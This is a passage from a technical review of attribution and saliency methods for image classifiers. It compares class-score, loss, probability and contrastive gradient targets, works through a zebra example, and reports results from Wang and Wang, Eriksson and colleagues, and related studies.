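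Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, had the same experience with GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. They describe class scores as the evidence for each class and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given that evidence. Maximising class scores produced better-looking images than maximising probabilities, but they weren't sure why. Simonyan's explanation was the standard one, but they also suggested that the softmax may just be hard to optimise through. Work on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) had sometimes run into this difficulty and avoided it with an equivalent objective that uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores. When Olah and colleagues tried this objective, it seemed no better than the raw probability.

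That result slightly favours the standard explanation. At the start of the optimisation, a class among 1,000 might have a probability of about 0.001. The probability gradient is then a thousandth of the size of the log-probability gradient but points in the same direction. Taking the logarithm should therefore have helped, at least at the start, if tiny gradients were the whole problem, but it would have changed nothing important if the problem was their direction. The result is only a practical observation, though, reported without measurements.

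They also found a remedy that still optimises the probability. A generative model, trained to produce realistic images, can restrict the search to images that look natural. They write that when this restriction is strong, the probability can be a very principled thing to optimise. Presumably the optimiser can no longer raise the probability much by adding unnatural patterns that lower the other classes' scores, so it has to make the image show the class.

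This argument only partly carries over to attribution. Generating an image takes many steps, each building on the last, so the target determines the final picture and the size of the gradient affects whether the process makes progress. An attribution map evaluates the gradient once, at an existing photograph, and software can rescale the result. The poor images that came from maximising probabilities therefore don't show that probability gradients make poor maps. The influence of rival classes does carry over, since the saddle's value of −0.6 in the loss gradient is the same effect that would put a negative saddle in the generated picture. But the saddle would be useful in a map for someone who wants to know why the network didn't choose horse, even though it spoils a generated picture of a zebra. Simonyan and colleagues also use the class score for their saliency maps, but don't give a separate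 argument for it there.

### Saturation

*GAUGE* uses the gradient of the predicted class's score to avoid saturation. The method deals with inputs that have missing parts, such as a heart scan without the patient's other data. A separate model fills in the missing parts, and *GAUGE* then scores each small piece of the input by how much the prediction depends on it, so that the classifier can give low-scoring pieces less weight. To get a piece's score, the method multiplies the gradient by the piece's values and sums the absolute values of the products.

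The appendix to *GAUGE* compares the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the predicted class's score. The derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores is $p_y - 1$ for the predicted class and $p_k$ for each other class, and all of these approach zero as $p_y$ approaches one. The derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to itself is always 1. *GAUGE* concludes that the loss may underestimate the contribution of informative pieces. It also cites Integrated Gradients as a method that works before the softmax, which is how it is often used but not how it was originally defined.

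The appendix gives no measurements to support this choice. The paper compares five ways of scoring the pieces on six benchmarks, and its own method does best, averaging 85.62 against 84.72 for the plain size of the gradient and 84.34 for random scores. But both gradient-based methods differentiate the class score, so the experiment doesn't test the loss. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method that attributes a network's output to its internal components, also starts from class scores because the softmax gradient vanishes for confident predictions, and it leaves attributing probabilities to future work.

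Adding a constant of about 3.5 to the zebra score shows how saturation affects a single map. The probabilities become 0.98 for zebra, 0.015 for horse and 0.005 for car, but the rival weights are still $0.015/0.02 = 0.75$ for horse and $0.005/0.02 = 0.25$ for car.

| Feature | Negative loss gradient at 0.6 | Negative loss gradient at 0.98 | Either one, divided by its largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
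| Stripes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Hooves | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Saddle | −0.6 | −0.03 | −0.75 |
| Wheels | −0.2 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every entry in the loss-gradient map is a twentieth of its former size, so the rescaled map is exactly the same. The loss gradient underestimates the stripes only in absolute terms, because it underestimates everything else by the same factor. In a real network, a change that makes the classifier more confident usually also changes the underlying gradients and the relative probabilities of the other classes, which can alter the rescaled map.

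Lerma and Lucas suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with class scores because the method is prone to vanishing gradients. This reason is weak for a single heatmap that someone rescales before viewing. The size of the gradient matters more when software compares it with a fixed number or combines it with other gradients.

#### Thresholds and averages

In *GAUGE*, the size of the scores matters only for some inputs. The method turns each piece's score $s$ into a gate between 0 and 1 by subtracting a learned threshold, dividing by a learned scale, and applying a sigmoid. When an input has more than three pieces, the method first standardises the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A factor of one twentieth on every score then cancels, unless the standard deviation falls below a floor of $10^{-6}$. Four of the six benchmarks use this standardisation, so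 saturation would have made almost no difference there. The loss might still have given different results on those benchmarks because of the rivals, but the appendix doesn't discuss that.

On the other two benchmarks, which have only two or three pieces per input, the method uses raw scores. The threshold starts at 0.5 and the scale at 1, so a score of 2 gives a gate of about 0.82. If saturation shrinks the score to 0.1, the gate falls to about 0.40, and the classifier gives that piece of evidence less weight because it was already confident in its answer. Training can move the threshold, but the same threshold applies to both confident and unconfident predictions.

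Using the class score does not completely remove differences in gradient scale between inputs. When *GAUGE* skipped standardisation on its two heart-disease benchmarks, the area under the curve (a measure of how well a classifier separates sick from healthy patients) fell by 1.94 and 1.67 points. The unstandardised scores came from class-score gradients, which evidently differ a good deal in scale from one patient to the next even without a softmax. These differences affect any comparison of brightness between two patients' maps, whether the maps use the loss or the class score.

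Saturation is a strong objection to using the ordinary loss for averages over many inputs, but it isn't by itself a reason to leave out the other classes' scores. The log-odds avoids saturation and still includes those scores, and it gave Yu and colleagues their large improvement in tracing facts to training documents.

#### Noise and rounding

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against class-score gradients, but one of their remarks helps the case for using them. They point out that the loss gradient is close to zero for confident predictions, so noise, such as that from the randomness of training, can easily dominate it. In the table, when the zebra probability is 0.6, an error of 0.01 is about 1 per cent of the value for stripes. When the probability is 0.98, the same error is a quarter of the value for stripes and as large as the value for hooves.

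Whether noise swamps the loss gradient depends on where the noise enters. If training leaves random errors in the class-score gradients, the factor $1-p_y$ scales the signal and the errors equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Srinivas and Fleuret's remark accompanies an example in which they add a small, rapidly varying function directly to the loss. The factor doesn't shrink noise added there, so that noise can swamp the gradient. Noise from ordinary training may not behave this way, because the loss is a fixed function of the class scores and the label.

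A better noise argument for the class score is that the difference between two class gradients can be noisier than either gradient alone, which has little to do with confidence. Subtracting the horse gradient from the zebra gradient removes the large part they share, but their independent errors don't cancel. This affects every form of contrast, including the log-odds.

Rounding is a more definite problem. Ordinary 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so if the rivals' probabilities add up to less than half of that, the computer stores $p_y$ as exactly 1. The negative loss gradient is $\nabla z_y - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$. When $p_y$ equals 1, the two zebra terms, $\nabla z_y$ and $-p_y \nabla z_y$, cancel completely, leaving only the rivals' small terms. The rescaled zebra map would then be proportional to 0 for stripes, −0.5 for hooves, −1.5 for the saddle, −0.5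 for wheels and −1 for grass.

This is a bad map because it omits the best evidence for a zebra and shows only evidence against one. Only a very confident classifier produces it, with a true-class score about 17 above the rivals' combined score (the logarithm of their summed exponentials). The class-score gradient avoids this problem, as does the log-odds gradient if the program computes it from the class scores rather than the rounded probability.

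#### Along a path

Path methods such as Integrated Gradients add up gradients from many inputs, so saturation can change the pattern of the attribution map as well as its overall magnitude. Suppose a classifier has two classes, zebra and horse, and the horse score stays at 0 along the path from a black image to the photograph. The animal's outline becomes visible in the first half of the path and raises the zebra score from 0 to 4, then the stripes become visible in the second half and raise it to 8.

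| Feature | Attribution of the class score | Attribution of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 4 | 0.482 |
| Stripes | 4 | 0.018 |

The outline and the stripes add the same amount to the zebra score, but the outline gets about 27 times as much of the probability. If the stripes had become visible first, they would have received the larger share. Both columns satisfy completeness, and the probability did change very little in the second half. Still, it's hard to see why a feature should matter less because it appears at a higher brightness, when the method varies brightness only to get from the baseline to the photograph.

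Lerma and Lucas instead recommend using probabilities for path methods. They argue that these methods don't suffer from vanishing gradients, because even if some gradients along the path are zero, the total change from the baseline probably isn't, so the methods may give more robust results with probabilities. They are right about the total, but the example shows that almost all of it can still be attributed to whatever appeared first. They also have other reasons for preferring probabilities, which concern the common shift.

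#### When the class score saturates too

The claim that class scores don't saturate is only partly true. The derivative of $z_y$ with respect to itself is always 1, but attribution needs its derivative with respect to pixels or internal features, and the rest of the network can make that derivative small. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tested this on Inception, an ImageNet classifier, by scaling the pixel values of 30 randomly chosen images up from zero. For most images, the probability of the top class levelled off at around a fifth of full brightness, even when the final probability was well below 1. The class scores levelled off too, so the softmax alone doesn't explain this.

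The paper hypothesizes that this happens because the network has learned well. Early in training, important features have large gradients, which shrink only once the network has learned those features and the input lies far from the boundary between classes.

This second kind of saturation does more harm to a single map. The softmax multiplies all the entries by the same factor, which rescaling undoes. Inside the network, the score can stop responding to one feature but not another, as with the function that stops rising at $x = 1$, and rescaling can't restore the lost feature. The class-score gradient fixes only the softmax problem, and so does the log-odds gradient. Yu and colleagues prove that the log-odds gradient can't vanish with respect to the class scores, but they note that a similar guarantee for the model's weights would need a further assumption about the network between the weights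 and the scores. A guarantee for input features would also need such an assumption.

### Covering the object

A more practical argument is that heatmaps made from class scores tend to cover the object. Wang and Wang argue for comparing classes, but they conclude that explanations of class scores localise better, while explanations of probabilities focus more on the contrast between classes. They say the choice should depend on what the user wants. Their conclusion about localisation is somewhat more credible because they prefer the other method. However, their main experiments measure how predictions change when they alter the image, not how much of a heatmap falls on the object.

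A zebra and a horse share legs, hooves and a general shape, all of which can raise both class scores. The zebra score's map keeps these shared parts and so covers most of the animal, while the contrast between the two scores subtracts them and leaves mainly the stripes. When the two most likely classes are similar birds, as in many of Wang and Wang's examples, the class-score heatmaps for both look much the same because both cover the bird.

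*Finer-CAM* (2025), which presents a method for telling similar classes apart, argues that ordinary heatmaps include regions that are just as predictive of similar classes, and that these obscure the fine details that identify the right one. Its method compares the class with similar classes, and the user can adjust the strength of the comparison to move from a coarse outline of the object to small distinguishing details. The outline is more useful for cutting a zebra out of a photograph, but it includes many parts of the animal that are irrelevant to how the network distinguished it from a horse.

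Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to cut out objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, although their network had been trained only on image labels, without boxes or outlines. They took the pixels above the 95th percentile of saliency as samples of the object's colours and those below the 30th as samples of the background. A standard segmentation program then extended the object region to pixels of similar colour. With five guesses allowed per image, the method failed on 46.4 per cent of the test set. This was better than their entry from the year before, which used full supervision on the same data and failed on 50.0 per cent, but well behind the winner's 29.9 per cent.

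"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" adds colour segmentation because a saliency map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object. A pixel-level class-score gradient therefore doesn't reliably cover an object on its own, and the segmentation accounts for part of the result. The paper also doesn't test the same procedure with a loss gradient, which would have shown how much the choice between the class score and the loss mattered.

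The class score can also lead to the wrong object. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* gives the example of a photograph with a boxer dog and a tiger cat. Grad-CAM for the tiger cat highlights the boxer when it uses the class score, but not when it uses the probability. The paper calls the class-score map incorrect because keeping the highlighted region could lower the probability of the tiger cat. But if parts of the dog do raise the tiger-cat score, the map is correct about that score, even though it is a poor guide to where the cat is.

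A heatmap that covers the object isn't always a good explanation either. Wang and Wang warn that a network may base its prediction on something unexpected, such as a person in the corner of the picture, and that people tend to trust a heatmap more when it matches what they see in the image. In the zebra example, grass contributes more to the class score than stripes or hooves do. A faithful map of that score would be brightest on the ground around the animal and would do badly in a localisation test. It would also confirm that the worry about the savannah was justified.

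## The case for comparing the class with its rivals

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, whatever its value. Advocates of contrastive explanation conclude that a map for "zebra" should show why the classifier chose zebra rather than horse or car. Wang and Wang add that people who ask why a picture got a certain label usually mean "why this label and not another?" *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites Tim Miller's survey of over 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which found that people prefer contrastive explanations.

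Which features explain a classification depends on the alternative class it is compared with. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. They treat both "why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" as legitimate questions, and warn that users can misread a map if they don't know which one it is meant to answer.

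### Three ways to subtract the rivals

Let $c$ be the class to explain and $K$ the number of classes. The three common contrasts all start from the class-score gradient of $c$ and differ in what they subtract:

$$\text{mean:}\quad \nabla z_c - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq c}\nabla z_k$$

$$\text{top rival:}\quad \nabla z_c - \nabla z_r, \quad r = \text{the rival with the highest score}$$

$$\text{weighted:}\quad \nabla z_c - \sum_{k\neq c} a_k \nabla z_k, \quad a_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}$$

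For the zebra photograph, with probabilities of 0.6 for zebra, 0.3 for horse and 0.1 for car, they give:

| Feature | Class score | Mean contrast | Top-rival contrast | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hooves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Saddle | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Wheels | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three contrasts remove the grass, but the car counts as much as the horse in the mean contrast, a third as much in the weighted contrast, and not at all in the top-rival contrast.

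The mean contrast changes the maps little when there are many classes. On a classifier of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that mean-contrast Grad-CAM maps looked almost the same as ordinary ones. The better of their two explanations is that some rivals' maps are positive where others are negative, so they cancel out. They also blame the division by 199, but that only turns the sum of the 199 maps into an average, which would still be large if the maps agreed. The classifier also gives almost no probability to most of the rival species.

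The top-rival contrast has a different weakness. The two most likely classes are each other's top rivals, so their maps are exact opposites and the second adds nothing to the first. In one of Wang and Wang's pictures, the bird's head supports both the most likely class, groove-billed ani, and the third most likely, shiny cowbird, but it supports the cowbird more. The weighted contrast for the ani reflects this, while the top-rival contrast can't, because it leaves the cowbird out. In the zebra photograph, hooves support both zebra and horse over car, so the weighted contrast for hooves is 0.5 with zebra as the explained class and about 0.29 with horse, but the top-rival contrast is zero for both.

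The mean contrast came first, developed by Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They applied it to layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the features that contributed. For photographs containing both zebras and elephants, the ordinary method gave nearly the same map for either animal. Gu and colleagues made a second map for "non-zebra" by spreading the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes. They then subtracted this map from the zebra map and set negative values to zero.

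Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to giving the rivals equal shares. In their toy network, the penalties from two rivals cancel the feature most closely tied to the target class, and the relevance ends up on the wrong input. They instead start the backward pass from the gradient of the softmax, with $p_c(1-p_c)$ on the target and $-p_c p_k$ on each rival. If an elephant stands beside the target zebra, the elephant class subtracts much more than a class that isn't in the picture. Because the backward pass is linear in its starting values, the result is a weighted contrast between the target and its rivals. Wang and Wang proposed a weighted contrast for gradient methods in general three years later.

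### Contrast in one backward pass

A single backward pass from the probability gives the weighted contrast, up to a factor, just as one from the log-odds does. By the decomposition of the loss gradient,

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{k\neq c} a_k\nabla z_k\Big)$$

Let $M$ be the rule that turns a gradient into a map. If $M$ is linear, so that it preserves sums and multiples, then

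$$M(\nabla p_c) = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(M(\nabla z_c) - \sum_{k\neq c} a_k M(\nabla z_k)\Big)$$

The map made from the probability is therefore the weighted contrast of the class-score maps, multiplied by one number for the whole image. The plain gradient is linear because $M$ changes nothing, and gradient times input is linear because it multiplies each derivative by a feature value that is the same for every class. Grad-CAM is also linear before its final ReLU.

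Applying the ReLU before the subtraction can erase the contrast. Suppose that at one position the zebra heatmap is −1 and the horse heatmap is −3. The zebra-minus-horse contrast is 2, so this position favours zebra. If the ReLU has already set both values to zero, the contrast is 0. Wang and Wang leave out the ReLU because they treat a map's negative regions as contrastive features.

Other methods need similar fixes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tried the contrast with FullGrad, a gradient method that takes absolute values. They removed that step to make the method linear, but the maps were then negative everywhere and looked contrastive only after rescaling, which assumes that the positive and negative evidence is balanced.

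#### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients preserves differences between class scores. The map for $z_{\text{zebra}} - z_{\text{horse}}$ is exactly the zebra map minus the horse map. The weighted contrast is harder, because its weights depend on the input and so change along the path from the baseline to the photograph. For the probability, Integrated Gradients computes

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k\neq c} a_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)d\alpha$$

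where every $p$, every $a_k$ and every derivative takes its value at the current point on the path. In general, this isn't proportional to the difference between finished class-score maps with the photograph's own rival weights.

Wang and Wang include Integrated Gradients among the methods their framework covers, but in their argument they assume a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that layers add to their sums). In such a network, doubling the brightness of the input doubles every class score. The class-score gradients are then constant along the line from a black image to the input, so Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input. The weighted contrast of Integrated Gradients maps for class scores therefore matches gradient times input for the probability, but not Integrated Gradients for the probability, because the probabilities change along the path even though the class-score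 gradients don't.

The zebra photograph meets their condition because its class scores have no constants. Its feature values are 0.35 for stripes, 0.55 for hooves and 1 for grass. Subtracting the rivals' class-score maps, weighted by the photograph's rival weights, from the zebra's map gives stripes 72 per cent of the attribution and hooves 28 per cent. Integrated Gradients applied to the probability gives them 63 and 37 per cent. The three classes have equal probabilities at the all-zero baseline, so the car's rival weight starts at 0.5, and it falls to 0.25 by the end of the path. Hooves distinguish the zebra only from the car, so more of their attribution comes from the early part of the path.

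The gap is modest here. In a 1,000-class network of the same kind, every rival would start with a weight of 1/999, so the method would begin with the mean contrast and end with the weighted one. Anyone who wants Integrated Gradients to explain a particular comparison should fix the rival in advance. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does this for concepts extracted from a network's internal features. It attributes the difference between two chosen class scores to each concept, measured from a baseline. A positive value means the concept favours the first class over the second.

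### Which rival?

The most probable rival isn't always the one a user has in mind. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a picture has a cello on the right and a guitar on the left, and the classifier's probabilities are 0.839 for cello, 0.081 for acoustic guitar, 0.036 for banjo, 0.021 for violin and 0.008 for electric guitar. In a weighted contrast for cello, acoustic guitar has about half the total rival weight and violin only 13 per cent. The map would mostly distinguish the cello from the guitar, which helps to locate the cello but does little to explain why the classifier didn't call it a violin.

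Their solution is to contrast classes in two stages. Before the comparison, they run the classifier on its training images and group classes that often appear together among its top predictions. Cello and violin form one group, and the guitars and banjo form another. The first stage compares the groups to find the relevant object, and the second compares classes within a group to find the details that separate them. The groups come from the classifier's behaviour, so they can include classes that don't look alike. Computer mouse and keyboard form a group because they often appear on the same desk.

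*CASE* (2025) also uses the classifier's behavior to choose rivals. It takes the classes that the network most often confuses with the target on a validation set, averages their gradients, and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. With horse as the only rival, the zebra gradient becomes 2 for stripes, about 0.67 for hooves and grass, −0.67 for the saddle and 0 for wheels. Unlike subtraction, this leaves grass with two thirds of its value even though grass raises both scores equally, so the method reduces shared evidence without necessarily removing it.

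#### A loss towards a chosen rival

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) lets the user choose the rival. To answer "why P, rather than Q?", the method computes the cross-entropy loss as if Q were the correct label, backpropagates it to the last convolutional layer, and uses the resulting gradients in Grad-CAM. For a picture of a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the body. With flamingo as Q, the contrastive map highlights the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos.

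This loss doesn't compare only P and Q. For "why zebra, rather than car?", it gives the gradient of $-\log p_{\text{car}}$, which includes the horse:

| Feature | Zebra score minus car score | Gradient of the loss towards car |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 1.2 |
| Hooves | 2 | 1.8 |
| Saddle | 0 | 0.6 |
| Wheels | −2 | −1.8 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 |

The saddle affects neither the zebra score nor the car score, yet it gets a positive value because it raises the horse score and so makes car less likely. Attributions based on the loss measure how much each feature counts against car, which matches how much it favors zebra over car only when zebra has nearly all the remaining probability. The difference between the two class scores avoids this problem and also takes a single backward pass.

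When Q equals P, the loss is the ordinary one for the predicted class, and without the usual change of sign the map highlights whatever keeps the classifier from full confidence. In a photograph of a bull mastiff and a cat, Prabhushankar and colleagues found that the map for "bull mastiff" highlighted the cat. They also computed the contrasts with all 999 other ImageNet classes. Most of these highlighted the dog's face, since the face distinguishes a bull mastiff from unrelated classes such as golf ball and minibus. The contrast with boxer, a similar breed, highlighted the snout. They present these as examples and don't measure how well the maps perform.

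### Testing the contrast

In the first of their two main experiments, Wang and Wang used nine convolutional networks and all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. For each image, they computed a gradient for the target class and shifted every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign, in one, two or ten steps. They compared the class-score gradient with the mean, top-rival and weighted contrasts. The weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the networks' accuracy the most. Changes in the class score didn't match changes in accuracy, because a pixel shift can raise the target's score while raising a rival's score even more.

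Eriksson and colleagues had trouble repeating this test from the published description. The paper limits the change to each pixel to 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, but Wang and Wang told them that the actual limit was 0.003. The printed formula for enforcing the limit also swaps the minimum and maximum, so it wouldn't keep the pixels within the limit. With these corrections, they reproduced the result. The weighted and top-rival contrasts raised the probability and accuracy, while the class-score gradient and the mean contrast mainly raised the class score. Subtracting rivals therefore isn't enough by itself, since the mean contrast subtracts all of them and still behaves much like the class-score gradient.

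#### Blurring the birds

The second experiment made much larger changes. Wang and Wang fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on five datasets of similar-looking birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They selected images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, so that the top class had a real competitor. They made Grad-CAM maps for the top two classes, from the class score and from the weighted contrast, and blurred the image in either the negative or the positive regions of each map. They then measured each class's share of the two classes' combined probability.

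These are the results for the second most likely class, whose share should rise when only its positive regions stay sharp and fall when only its negative regions do:

| Dataset | Original share | Positive regions kept: class score | Positive regions kept: contrast | Negative regions kept: class score | Negative regions kept: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
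| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

The contrast does better in every row. For the birds, the class-score map hardly works, because keeping its negative regions raises the second class's share only slightly more than keeping its positive ones does. Some of that rise may come from the blurring itself, which removes evidence for both classes and could push their shares towards 0.5 wherever it is applied. A comparison with randomly chosen regions would show how large this effect is, but the paper doesn't report one.

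The class-score map failed on a photograph to which the classifier assigned probabilities of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. Blurring the negative regions of the albatross's class-score map should have raised the albatross's probability, but it fell below 0.05. The remaining regions supported both birds, but the fulmar more. Blurring the negative regions of the contrast map instead raised the albatross to 0.835 and lowered the fulmar to 0.002.

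Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment on the birds and obtained similar numbers. The second class's share rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the class score and to 0.759 with the contrast. They blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so the contrast's larger effect can't be due to a difference in blurred area. XGradCAM, a variant that weights the derivatives differently, gave 0.504 and 0.785. They couldn't reproduce the look of the published heatmaps. Their own had much larger negative regions, probably because the two groups drew them differently.

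#### When one class dominates

Eriksson and colleagues also tested the images that Wang and Wang left out, those whose second class had a probability below 0.1. The top class's average share started at 0.985. Blurring the negative regions lowered it to 0.981 with the class-score map and 0.979 with the contrast. Keeping only the negative regions lowered it to 0.442 and 0.351, a smaller gap than in the main experiment.

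The first comparison could hardly have shown an advantage, since a share of 0.985 can barely rise. But Eriksson and colleagues also saw no visible difference between the two kinds of heatmap when the second class had a probability near zero. They suggest that the remaining probability is then spread over many rivals whose maps cancel out. They also found that gradients tend to be larger for classes with higher scores, so a dominant class's own gradient outweighs its rivals'. Neither effect has to occur in every classifier. In the zebra example, raising zebra's probability to 0.98 left the horse and car with the same rival weights, and the contrast differed from the class score as much as before. For bird pictures with one dominant class, though, the choice of target seems to matter much less than Wang and Wang's main table suggests.

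#### Vision transformers

In the same reproduction, Eriksson and colleagues tried the method on a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. The network, fine-tuned on the food dataset, gave mostly meaningless Grad-CAM maps with either target. They think this is because a position in a late layer no longer corresponds closely to the same position in the picture. The good examples they show are rare cases from layers they selected by hand.

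They had better results with gradient-weighted attention rollout, which follows the exchange of information between patches back through the layers. In an image of pad thai and rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and using the probability made the maps more detailed. When one class dominated and several others had probabilities of around 0.05, the two targets gave similar maps. The extension shows that the method can run on transformers, but they did not measure whether the contrast helps there.

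### Is the test circular?

A map made from the probability does better in tests that measure the probability. Eriksson and colleagues confirm Wang and Wang's numbers but call this outcome obvious, and for the pixel-shifting experiment they are right. If each pixel may move by at most $\epsilon$, then to a first approximation, moving every pixel in the direction of the sign of $\nabla p_c$ increases $p_c$ most. The weighted contrast has exactly those signs. By the same reasoning, following the signs of the class-score gradient raises the class score most. The experiment confirms on nine networks a result that follows from calculus, but it doesn't show that one map explains a classifier better than the other.

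The blurring experiment is less circular. Grad-CAM maps start as a 14 by 14 grid, and blurring whole regions changes a picture far more than the small shifts a gradient describes, so the contrast could have failed. Its success shows that a local calculation can predict how a large change affects the competition between two classes. The experiment also shows that the sign of a class-score map is a poor guide to that competition. It can't show that users should care about the competition. Someone interested in what the network uses as evidence for an albatross would measure the albatross score after blurring, which the paper doesn't report.

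Elisha and colleagues argue that a test should match the question the map is meant to answer. Ordinary deletion tests track only the target class, so they don't show whether a map separates it from a particular rival. Xie and colleagues proposed a score that multiplies the target's probability by one minus the rivals' probability as pixels are removed. Elisha and colleagues object that multiplying mixes the two effects and penalises maps when the rival's probability is low from the start. They instead measure the difference between the two probabilities, which is easier to interpret but still gives probability-based maps the same built-in advantage because it uses softmax probabilities.

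#### Evidence that doesn't use the probability

Gu and colleagues replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch around the highest point of each map with average pixel values and recorded how far the true class's score fell on the ImageNet validation images. A larger drop means that the map highlighted a more important patch.

| Network | Random patch | Plain gradient | Guided Backpropagation | Relevance propagation | With mean contrast | With reversed weights |
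|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.203 |
| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.376 | 0.448 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.391 |

Contrasting the class with its rivals improved relevance propagation on both networks, even though the measure does not take the rivals into account. The improvement on VGG16 was small, and Guided Backpropagation did best there without contrast.

The last column makes it doubtful that the gain comes from comparing zebra with its rivals. Gu and colleagues also represented "non-zebra" by reversing the signs of zebra's own weights in the final layer, without using any other class. This worked about as well as subtracting the rivals. Both methods remove the parts of the picture that relevance propagation highlights for almost any class, such as strong edges, and this may account for most of the gain.

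The two versions also performed similarly on VGG16 in a localisation test, which checked whether the strongest parts of a map fell within a box around the object. Both beat ordinary relevance propagation throughout. Iwana and colleagues ran a similar test with their probability-weighted version, which did better than the other forms of relevance propagation. But Guided Grad-CAM, which uses the class score, was more accurate until the test included about two thirds of the map's positive pixels. Evidently, a contrast can improve localisation for a method that barely distinguishes between classes, but the improved method may still not beat a class-score method that already distinguishes between them.

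Contrast had a clearer advantage when Iwana and colleagues explained the second most likely class. They masked a small patch at the highest point of each map and measured that class's probability. Guided Grad-CAM now did worse than both contrastive methods. With ordinary relevance propagation, masking the patch raised the second class's probability, presumably because the patch lay on the main object. Although this test uses the probability, a rise is still a failure, because the map was supposed to show evidence for that class.

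#### Matching maps to labels

Xie and colleagues tested whether contrast helps people. They showed participants a picture, two heatmaps and two easily confused labels, such as "ambulance" and "police van", and asked which heatmap belonged to which label. Half of the 120 participants were postgraduates who had worked with image classifiers, and half were first-year students who had not. Each person saw maps from only one method.

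| Method | Accuracy, experienced group | Accuracy, inexperienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate map for each class | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One-stage contrast with all other top classes | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Two-stage contrast within groups | 0.83 | 0.75 |

With two maps and two labels, guessing would be right about half the time, so the separate maps didn't help people tell which was which. This is strong evidence that contrast makes the maps for similar classes easier to tell apart, and the scoring doesn't use any of the network's outputs.

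It is weaker evidence about gradients, because the maps came from RISE, which covers random parts of a picture and records how the output changes, and because the one-stage method multiplied maps instead of subtracting them. Matching also tests how recognisable the highlighted features are. A map that highlights the red cross on an ambulance is easy to match with its label whether or not the network relied on the cross. Xie and colleagues check faithfulness separately, using the probability-based score that Elisha and colleagues criticise.

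### Letting classes compete for pixels

Rival classes can also determine which pixels appear in the map. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute gradient times input for every class. They keep a pixel with a positive value only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a pixel with a negative value only if no other class gives it a lower one. They set all other pixels to zero. The rule resembles the "active" and "inactive" maps of Llorente and colleagues, except that it compares gradients multiplied by the input.

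The rule either keeps a pixel at its full class-score value or removes it from the map. In the zebra photograph, grass has a value of 1 for all three classes. Ties count as wins, so grass stays in the zebra map at full strength. If the horse's weight for grass were 1.01, the rule would remove grass from the map, while the weighted contrast for grass would change only slightly, from 0 to about −0.008.

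Gupta and Arora wanted attribution maps to pass two checks that another group had proposed. One replaces some of a trained network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels. A map that looks the same afterwards can't show much of what the original network learned. On a VGG-19 network, ordinary gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after they randomised any one layer, but with competition the map went almost blank. On handwritten digits with shuffled labels, the outline of a 3 also disappeared only with competition.

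The blank maps are partly a result of the rule. If a randomised network's gradients are random, each of its 1,000 classes is equally likely to win a pixel, so the chosen class loses nearly all of them. Almost any winner-takes-all rule would therefore pass the check. It is more informative that the trained network's maps do not go blank. Gupta and Arora explain that a class can score highly only if its gradient lines up with the input, which helps the predicted class win pixels. Judging by eye, they find the trained network's maps about as good as the ordinary ones.

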